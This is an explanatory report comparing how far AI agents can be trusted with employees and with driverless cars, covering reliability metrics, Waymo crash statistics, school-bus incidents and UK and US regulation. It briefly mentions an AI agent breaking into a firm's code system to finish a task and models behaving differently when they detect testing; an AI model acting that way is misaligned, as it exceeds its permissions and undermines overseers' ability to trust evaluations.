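# Can AI agents become as trustworthy as human employees? The comparison with self-driving cars

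## What does it mean to compare AI agents with employees and with driverless cars?

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to work toward a goal a person gave it, taking many steps with tools such as files, email accounts, websites or a bank's payment page. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model but produces only text, and a person decides what to do with it. Companies have begun to give agents work that employees used to do, sometimes with their own logins and permissions, so they must decide how far to trust agents that sometimes make mistakes. People often compare agents with employees, whom firms trust although they make mistakes and occasionally steal, and with driverless cars, whose makers defend them by comparing their crashes with those of human drivers.

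A company that pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month could use either a chatbot or an agent. With a chatbot, the accounts clerk pastes in an invoice, asks whether the total adds up, and then decides whether to pay. An agent does the rest of the job as well. It opens the mailbox, reads the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from the attachment, looks for a matching order in the purchasing system, and enters the transfer at the bank. If it misreads a digit in the attachment, the money still leaves the account two steps later, possibly without anyone having checked the steps in between.

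How reliable an agent has to be depends on whether a person approves its work before it takes effect or its output is the final action. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues make this distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton study that borrows ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. They think human approval explains why programmers adopted AI coding assistants so widely despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that gets 90% of its tasks right but fails unpredictably on the other 10%, they write, can be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works on its own.

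### Accuracy, reliability and nines

Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right on average. An agent that correctly pays 9,900 of a company's 10,000 monthly invoices has an accuracy of 99%. Engineers often count accuracy in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. For this company, those levels mean 1,000, 100 and 10 wrong payments a month, as each additional nine cuts errors by 90%. Some industries aim for many more nines. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines for each hour in the air.

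Reliability includes not only how often a system succeeds, but also whether it succeeds consistently, withstands changed conditions, signals when it may be wrong and limits the severity of its failures. Two agents that both succeed 99% of the time can differ on all of these other measures.

Suppose Agent A and Agent B each process 10,000 invoices and pay 99% of them correctly. Agent A's 100 errors all come from a handful of suppliers who send handwritten bills. It fails on those bills every time and reports low confidence, and the bank usually rejects the payment. Agent B's errors can fall anywhere. It may pay the same invoice correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, with equal confidence, and occasionally it pays ten times the amount or sends the money to a stranger. The company can send the handwritten bills to a clerk and let Agent A handle the rest with almost no errors, but it would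 have to check all 10,000 of Agent B's invoices to find the 100 errors.

Rabanser and colleagues measure such differences. To score consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate *p* on that task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0. Agent A therefore gets 1, while Agent B, with a 99% chance on every invoice, gets 0.98², or about 0.96. These scores are close even though the difference between the agents is very large for an accounts department, which is a good reason to measure more than one thing. The Princeton group uses twelve metrics in all. To see whether performance holds up, they reword the instructions, reorder the fields in a database and make tools fail on purpose. They also ask the agent how confident it is and compare the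 answer with the outcome.

They also grade broken rules by severity, and they keep this safety score out of the overall average because a rare catastrophe would barely affect it. In their simulated customer-service tests, the most common violation was making wrong charges and refunds, which is also the one closest to the invoice agent's job.

### The parity argument

A company will give a new clerk its bank login within weeks, knowing that the clerk will mistype amounts and that, among many clerks, a few will embezzle. So it caps the payments one person can make, requires a second signature above some sum, and audits the books. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar case. A customer-support worker can give refunds and gift cards, and some customers will lie to get them, so the employer limits the refunds to ensure that one deceived worker costs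 it little. The paper advises firms that connect a model to their systems to ask what controls a human in the same role should have, and to build those.

The comparison with driverless cars introduces the idea of judging machines by a human standard. According to Futurism, Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, said publicly that the company talks about "when" and never "whether" one of its cars will kill somebody, and that society will accept such a death. This position is tenable because human drivers kill people every day.

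*The Autonomous Car Paradox*, an unsigned blog post from April 2026, makes both comparisons. It carries little authority, but it makes the whole case in one place. The post points out that developers at serious software firms can take their company down at any time. Firms accept this risk and reduce it by limiting access, requiring a colleague's review and keeping backups. The post argues that an agent is "much closer to that developer than to any piece of classical software". It also argues that since people accept human mistakes in traffic, they should accept machines that make fewer.

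This report uses "the parity argument" to mean the claim that an agent deserves the trust an employee gets once it fails no more often than the employee would. The argument has four premises.

1. Organisations trust people who err and sometimes betray them, and they manage this as a risk.
2. People may accept a machine when it does no worse than the human standard, as driverless cars show.
3. Agents can reach that standard, and someone can show that they have reached it.
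4. A failure by an agent is the same kind of loss as a failure by an employee, so equal rates mean equal risk.

If all four hold, a firm that trusts its clerk has no good reason to refuse an invoice agent that has the same error rate and works under the same caps and audits.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook but important. Engineers conventionally define risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its expected severity, so a clerk and an agent with the same failure rate can pose different risks. Suppose each gets 100 invoices wrong in a month. If the clerk's errors cost 50 euros on average and the agent's cost 500, the firm loses 5,000 euros through the clerk and 50,000 through the agent. Timing also matters, because a clerk makes a few errors a day and someone notices, while an agent that misreads a new invoice format could make the whole month's errors in one night.

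Opponents usually deny premise 4. They can grant that agents will one day err as rarely as clerks, and still expect the errors to be stranger, larger, or more likely to happen at the same time. Some critics also deny premise 3. They doubt that agents will reach that error rate, or that anyone could show it, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently when it isn't.

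Another objection to premise 2 is that the public does not reason this way. After a Waymo car hit a cat named KitKat in October 2025, a Semafor columnist observed that a human driver would have caused far less outrage. The columnist expected people to judge AI assistants the same way, tolerating a human assistant's occasional slips but not an AI that books a trip to Istanbul instead of Miami. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames this double standard on drivers' belief that they are all better than average, and thinks the belief is delaying cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Neither writer refutes premise 2, which concerns what it is reasonable to accept, but both give a company reason to expect that an invoice agent will get more blame than a clerk with the same error rate.

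### Coworkers, interns and virtual employees

The comparison with employees comes in large part from the companies that sell the models. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that agents "will eventually feel like virtual co-workers". His example was a software engineer with a few years' experience who needs a lot of supervision and is "surprisingly bad" at some things, and he asked readers to imagine a million of them. Two months later Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told Axios (*Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*, 2025) to expect "virtual employees" on corporate networks within a year, with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords. Clinton meant this partly as a warning. An AI employee trying to finish a task might break into the system where a firm tests and merges its code, and he asked who would then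 be responsible for an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks.

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which companies can "hire AI coworkers", each with an identity and explicit permissions (OpenAI, 2026). The company said it had looked at how firms already scale up their human workforce and concluded that AI coworkers also need onboarding, feedback and access to the right systems.

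Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles and regular evaluation. Others compare agents to interns. Fortune (2026) credits this comparison to Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, and describes a manager who gives an agent a client briefing to draft, checks the draft closely, coaches the agent and gradually gives it more duties. Manu Kumar Jain, who used to run the phone maker Xiaomi in India, also compares agents to capable interns who have yet to earn trust. NDTV Profit's *Trust, Not Benchmarks, Will Decide Race* reported in October 2026 that he uses four or five of the leading agents but gives none of them access to his main email account or credit card, for fear that they would send a wrong message or make a wrong payment.

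Most of these people are saying something weaker than the parity argument. They recommend managing an agent as one manages staff, which extends premise 1 to machines but leaves open whether equal failure rates mean equal risk. In practice, people tend to confuse the two ideas, and calling an agent an employee may change how people check its work. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that 31% already described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed agents on its organisation chart. The researchers then gave the managers documents with errors to review, telling each manager that the work came from an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex, or an AI team member called Alex-3. Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference. Among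 managers whose firms already had AI employees, those who reviewed Alex-3's work checked it 16% less intensively than those who thought it came from a tool. This subgroup result deserves some caution, but less checking would be a mistake for a firm whose invoice agent resembles Agent B.

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected that AI models hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods with confidence, less than humans do but "in more surprising ways" (Business Today, 2025). He added that it depends on how one measures. He could point to tests in which Claude models had beaten people on factual questions. Fewer errors would support premise 3, at least for quizzes, which differ from work such as paying invoices. Surprising errors count against premise 4, because firms built their caps and audits around the mistakes that clerks make.

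Other doubters come from security. *AI & Humans* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, expects old principles of human management to work well for teams that mix people and agents, but calls the behaviour of AI systems that make mistakes "truly bizarre". Martin and Mercer, in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, similarly borrow from the way organisations guard against their own staff while insisting on "profound differences between humans and AI". A sponsored post by the company QA on the site of ISACA, an association of IT auditors, argues that staff keep fairly predictable hours, have known roles and can explain themselves when asked, and that agents do none of this. QA has an interest in raising this worry, but its point about hours and scale is hard to dispute. The economist Daron Acemoglu objects to the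 aim of replacing people. In June 2026 he told MIT Technology Review, in a remark reproduced by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, that marketing agents as replacements for people was "a losing proposition" and that developers should instead optimise them to improve human capabilities.

The four premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 2 has the longest record, so this report starts with the human standard that people hold driverless cars to and how researchers showed that the cars beat it. Premise 1 needs figures on how often trusted employees fail, through carelessness, malice or an outsider's control of their access, and an account of what changes when a firm manages its agents' failures as the same sort of risk. Premise 3 depends on how reliable agents are now and whether they will add nines to their reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example), as driverless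 cars did. Andrej Karpathy, who once led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software, calls this slow climb the "march of nines". Premise 4 depends on whether agents that fail as rarely as people also fail in the same way, and whether a good record is enough to trust an agent as one trusts a colleague.

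## What human standard are driverless cars held to?

The second premise of the parity argument is that people may accept a machine once it does no worse than the human standard. For driverless cars, "as safe as a human" has at least four meanings, and a car can meet the standard in one sense but not in another.

The average driver is the easiest standard to meet. The average includes people who drive while drunk, sleepy or reading their phones, so a car that only matched it would leave the roads as deadly as they are now. A careful and competent driver is sober, pays attention and follows the rules. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain, where courts can convict someone who falls below it of careless driving.

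A higher standard is to compare the car with the best human drivers, though people do not always describe it that way. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a test for automated lane-keeping in which "careful and competent" means good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, for which few motorists would qualify.

The fourth standard, freedom from unreasonable risk, does not compare the car with a human driver. Suppose a car hits a child who stepped out from behind a parked van, and no human could have seen her in time. The car has done no worse than a person would have, but if one more cheap sensor would have detected her, its maker may still have left an unreasonable risk in place. A United Nations regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and also requires the system to be at least as safe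 as a competent and careful human driver.

### Britain chose the careful driver

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so "safely" and "legally". The Act defines these terms loosely, as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. To make these definitions more specific, the minister must write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars.

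British law requires the statement to pursue both aims, and a fleet could meet one without the other. If the cars drove as well as careful people but replaced only careful drivers, they would meet the first aim and do nothing for the second. A fleet of mediocre cars that took drunk people home at night might meet the second while failing the first.

None of this is in force yet. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published on 17 June, contains the first full draft of the statement. The consultation ran until 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the statement to go before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve it before the minister can authorise any car under the Act. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising government correspondence, gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

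Nearly all of the draft's ten principles describe behaviour. Cars should obey the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, drive predictably, and take particular care around children and disabled people. The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and a collision rate can be known only after the cars are on the road. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with humans must use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places and circumstances.

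The department also assumes that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible on the day of the test but less so later, because a software update can remove a behaviour that the examiner saw.

The public has not settled on one standard either. When the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, consulted on the question, every respondent agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. People in six workshops that the department commissioned liked the standard more when they learned that it was higher than that of the average driver. They usually described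 good driving by what a driver does, such as noticing hazards early, rather than by crash rates.

If a car breaks the rules, a company answers to the regulator. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a reputable, financially sound company with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to meet the test. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act gives a person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victims of a crash the car causes while driving itself, and can then pursue whoever was at fault.

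The UK Parliament allowed the minister to vary, suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation after a single traffic infraction, without having to show that the fleet's crash rate is bad. This matters a great deal for premise 2.

### The United States waits for defects

American federal law contains no comparable test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, sets standards for vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but its standards mostly assume a human driver, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal or hand brake in cars that no human will ever drive. Such a car would still have to stop within the usual distance, but NHTSA calls whether it brakes at the right moment "an independent question".

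NHTSA deals with that question after the fact. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes that involve automated driving, and NHTSA (2026) has sought to renew a reduced version of the requirement for three more years. When reports or news stories suggest a fault, the agency opens an investigation, which can lead to a recall. For a company like Waymo, which owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update, and the cars can stay on the road.

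In 2026 the US government did more to change the rules on how driverless cars are built than the rules on how they drive. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, lists proposals to exempt cars without manual controls from standards on gear displays, wipers and defrosters. NHTSA also withdrew a Biden-era plan for a voluntary safety programme, after companies indicated that few would join and safety advocates objected that a voluntary scheme was too weak. In June the US delegation backed a global technical regulation on automated driving at the UN, but the regulation has no legal force in the US until NHTSA writes its own rule.

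The United States may still adopt a driving standard. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends. If NHTSA does this, American rules will move toward the British approach.

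NHTSA can press a company to repair its cars, but compensation for victims is mostly a matter of state law. An Ohio bill described in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations* would hold the owner of a driverless car responsible for its traffic violations and require ride companies to carry $1 million in insurance. Mike Maillis, an injury lawyer who supports the bill and thinks driverless cars are safer than ordinary ones, worries that victims would have to prove a design flaw to get compensation. He wants strict liability, under which the owner or manufacturer pays for injuries without the victim having to prove a flaw.

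### The school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street toward a school bus that was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passed close to the children and drove off down the other side. All 50 states require drivers to remain stopped in this situation. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Since Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

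The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses in autumn 2025. In one of them, a car stopped and then set off while a student was crossing the street. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release it had deployed widely in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on.

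Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board reviewed the problem, along with figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and still decided on a recall. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

A crash rate could not have revealed this fault, because nobody crashed. Violations per mile can also mislead. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks when police issued those 12 citations, or roughly one citation per million miles. That rate looks low because on nearly all of those miles there was no stopped school bus to pass. The useful figure would be violations per stopped bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same streets.

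The violations continued after the update, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth human driver passed while it waited. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by the driver behind it.

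People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed that bus. The sixth, a Waymo car, passed it after a person assisting the car gave it a wrong answer. The Waymo car did rather well compared with the other traffic on that street, since it at least stopped, but all six vehicles fell short of the standard of a careful and competent driver. The case also shows that a driverless car's record depends partly on the people who assist it.

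On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

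### The child in Santa Monica

The second case involves an injury, and it is much less clear that the car did anything wrong. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She hurried into the road from between that car and a large SUV, and an empty Waymo car hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph before it braked. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

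Waymo argued that the crash showed the benefit of its technology. It told the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026) that the car had braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a car at 14 mph has more than five times as much as the same car at 6 mph.

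But Waymo compares its car with a human "in this same situation", which tests the braking but not how the car approached the scene. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) set out to examine whether the car had approached with "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour, and the children nearby. There were also a crossing guard and several double-parked cars. A careful driver might have been doing 10 mph and never touched the girl, or might have been doing 17 mph and hit her harder. The NTSB's preliminary report names no cause.

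Driverless cars therefore face two tests. The first is statistical and compares how often machines and people cause harm over many miles. The second is whether a competent driver would have committed a particular act. The second test is not always harsher. The Atlanta car fails it despite hurting nobody, but the Santa Monica car, which hurt a child, may pass.

### Good averages and bad acts

Some people think this attention to single incidents leads to more deaths. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that darkened traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests for confirmation faster than the staff could answer, and some cars stopped and blocked intersections with their hazard lights on. The incident made the news, although by Waymo's account its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash.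 About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and these deaths do not make the news. Slotkin is in effect complaining that drivers who think they are above average hold the cars to the best-driver standard.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled many possible futures, and allowing the cars earlier saved more lives over the long run in all of them. In some, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives, because human drivers go on causing fatal crashes during the wait.

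This is a strong argument against delay. But it is based on total deaths, so a fleet that saved many adults on motorways and endangered a few children at bus stops would count as an improvement. Counting deaths also leaves out other kinds of harm. Morrison has complained that driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews, who have no spare people to move them.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has long worked on the safety of automated vehicles, accepts comparing robotaxis with human drivers but rejects using averages to excuse such behaviour. Under a post on the school bus investigation, a reader who said that most drivers commit ten or more violations a day asked him whether it would be worth accepting cars that are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations. Koopman answered that it will take years to learn how the statistics turn out at scale, and called Waymo's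 claims overstated. Until then, he expects people to compare robotaxis with humans incident by incident, because "this is what society will demand in practice".

This prediction has held up well, judging by the attention the school buses received. It doesn't settle what people *should* accept, though, and Koopman concedes that judging by incidents may not be best on purely utilitarian grounds. The treatment of human drivers gives a better reason to judge by incidents. A driver who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket even after twenty years without a crash, because that record does not protect the child in front of the bus.

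Regulators can usually require repairs to driverless cars without giving up the lives that the cars save. RAND's calculation concerns whether to allow the cars on the road, while Koopman's complaint concerns what to require of them once they are there. Waymo could update every affected car within two weeks and keep the fleet running. The two goals conflict only when a repair fails and the remaining remedy is to take the cars off the road, for example during school hours, because some of their passengers would then travel with human drivers instead.

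### What premise 2 may claim

Driverless cars support a narrower version of premise 2 than the parity argument needs. British law, the UN regulation and even Koopman treat human driving as a fair standard, so it is reasonable to accept a machine that makes mistakes. But the law's standard is a careful and competent driver. It is not enough for a car to be safer than an average that includes drunk drivers, and a good overall record does not excuse an act that a careful driver would have avoided.

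Robotaxis spread in the United States without a federal ruling that they matched human drivers, under a system that lets them operate until someone finds a defect. Their spread is therefore weaker evidence of human-level driving than it may seem. It does show that people will tolerate a machine when a known company is responsible for it and a regulator can intervene, but those conditions are less settled for AI agents.

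The company with 10,000 invoices a month should therefore compare the agent with a careful clerk who handles the same kinds of invoice. If the agent pays ten times the ordered amount to a bank account that changed the day before, that counts against it even in a month when it made fewer errors than the clerk. If it pays a forged invoice that would have fooled any careful clerk, the company loses money but has no reason to trust the agent less than the clerk.

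## How was it shown that driverless cars beat human drivers?

Most of the evidence that driverless cars crash less often than people is about one company, Waymo. NHTSA makes every American operator report its crashes but not its miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to study. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver on board. Waymo's safety page gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, and about 3 serious ones where human drivers would have had 58.

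### From crash reports to a rate

Waymo's crash rate is the easier half of the comparison to calculate. The company's researchers use its federal crash reports to count the rider-only crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo and regardless of fault, then divide by the miles driven. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the rate was 0.67 crashes per million miles over 82.4 million miles, or about 55 crashes.

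Calculating the human crash rate takes more work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers do it. They start with police crash records and state estimates of how far people drive. They then limit the data to passenger vehicles, the counties where Waymo operates, and the types of road its cars were using, which excludes freeways.

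They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the human total includes both drivers' miles. When a Waymo and a human driver collide, only one of the vehicles belongs to Waymo's fleet. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first number would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

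The researchers then raise the human rate by nearly half to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so every 68 crashes in police records stand for 100 real ones. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Finally, the researchers adjust for location. People crash more per mile in dense neighbourhoods, and Waymo's customers take many rides in them, so they weight the human crash rate in each small area by the miles Waymo drove there. The resulting human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A single national average would have made Waymo's cars look too safe in Phoenix and not safe enough in San Francisco.

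An early comparison, made without such steps, found hardly any difference between driverless cars and human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared about a million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco with the record of Uber drivers there, and found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for the Uber drivers. But at that time companies had to tell NHTSA about any physical contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never report. Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had around 60 crashes per million miles in the same comparison, so one company's result is a poor guide to another's.

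### What the insurers found

Waymo's researchers made their own benchmark, so it is useful to have a study from outside the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the driverless crashes that a human driver would not have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

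The three researchers took all companies' federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged the duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter of these because the car was on private property, a person was driving, or nothing that counted as a crash had happened. For the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. If no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case. Including doubtful cases, 159 crashes met this test, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

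Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, which could have distorted the total, but the difference is still 67% when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mix of cities.

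In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. Waymo's figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is statistically compatible with any true rate between roughly 0.4 and 13. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and calculates that it had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

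The table below gives injury crashes per million miles in both analyses. Waymo's analysis covers its whole record through June 2026 and includes Atlanta in the total, while the insurers' covers 2021 to 2024.

| City | Waymo cars, by Waymo | Human drivers, by Waymo | Waymo cars, by Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, by Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
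| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

The overall reduction is slightly above 80% in both analyses, but their human crash rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's researchers weighted their figure toward the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. I would not rely much on the exact percentage for any one city.

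The IIHS study is also less independent than it looks, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read such descriptions from all the companies. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the companies' text. Companies evidently describe crashes in a way that favours their cars. The main pattern still held when Jang used the points of contact instead. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck someone else about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

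Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare its cars with human drivers using liability claims rather than police records. People file these claims against the insurer of whoever they blame for a crash, so the claims reflect fault at least roughly. According to Waymo's summary of the study, its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over about 25 million miles. Newer cars have better safety equipment than the average car on the road, so Swiss Re also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

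Police records, crash descriptions and insurance claims can each be misleading, but for different reasons. It would take a remarkable coincidence for all three to be wrong by enough to make a fleet that is no safer than human drivers look safer.

### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and the evidence about them is much weaker. In the 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove that it kills no more people than human drivers do.

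Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so for them *F* is 0.0000000109. A clean record is convincing only if a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be unlikely to achieve it by luck. With 95% confidence, that means a chance of at most 5%:

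(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F* ≈ 275 million miles.

As a rule of thumb, the number of miles without an event needed to rule out a given rate of that event is three divided by the rate. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to rule out a rate that high.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to 275 million, but the formula works only for a record without deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) counts two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, neither directly caused by Waymo. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Leaving out such deaths would be unfair to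 human drivers, because the human rate also includes deaths the driver could not have prevented.

Each death raises the distance required. A fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and a fleet with two deaths needs about 578 million. Those distances would show that the fleet is safer than human drivers without showing by how much. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

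Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's record on deaths was worse than the human one. Waymo had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive around 80 million miles for every death. But two crashes are too few to support his conclusion. The comparison also repeats the error of comparing crashed vehicles with crashes, because a collision between two human drivers that kills one person adds one death to the national count, although two drivers took part. Teoh and colleagues give a better figure, with human drivers taking part in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles, so Waymo's two don't show that it is either safer or more dangerous.

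The choice of benchmark therefore matters as much as the mileage. Against a rate of 2.2, a record with two fatal crashes would need about 286 million miles instead of 578 million. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo's head of safety research, Trent Victor, accepts that the company has not yet driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, but it is not direct evidence of them.

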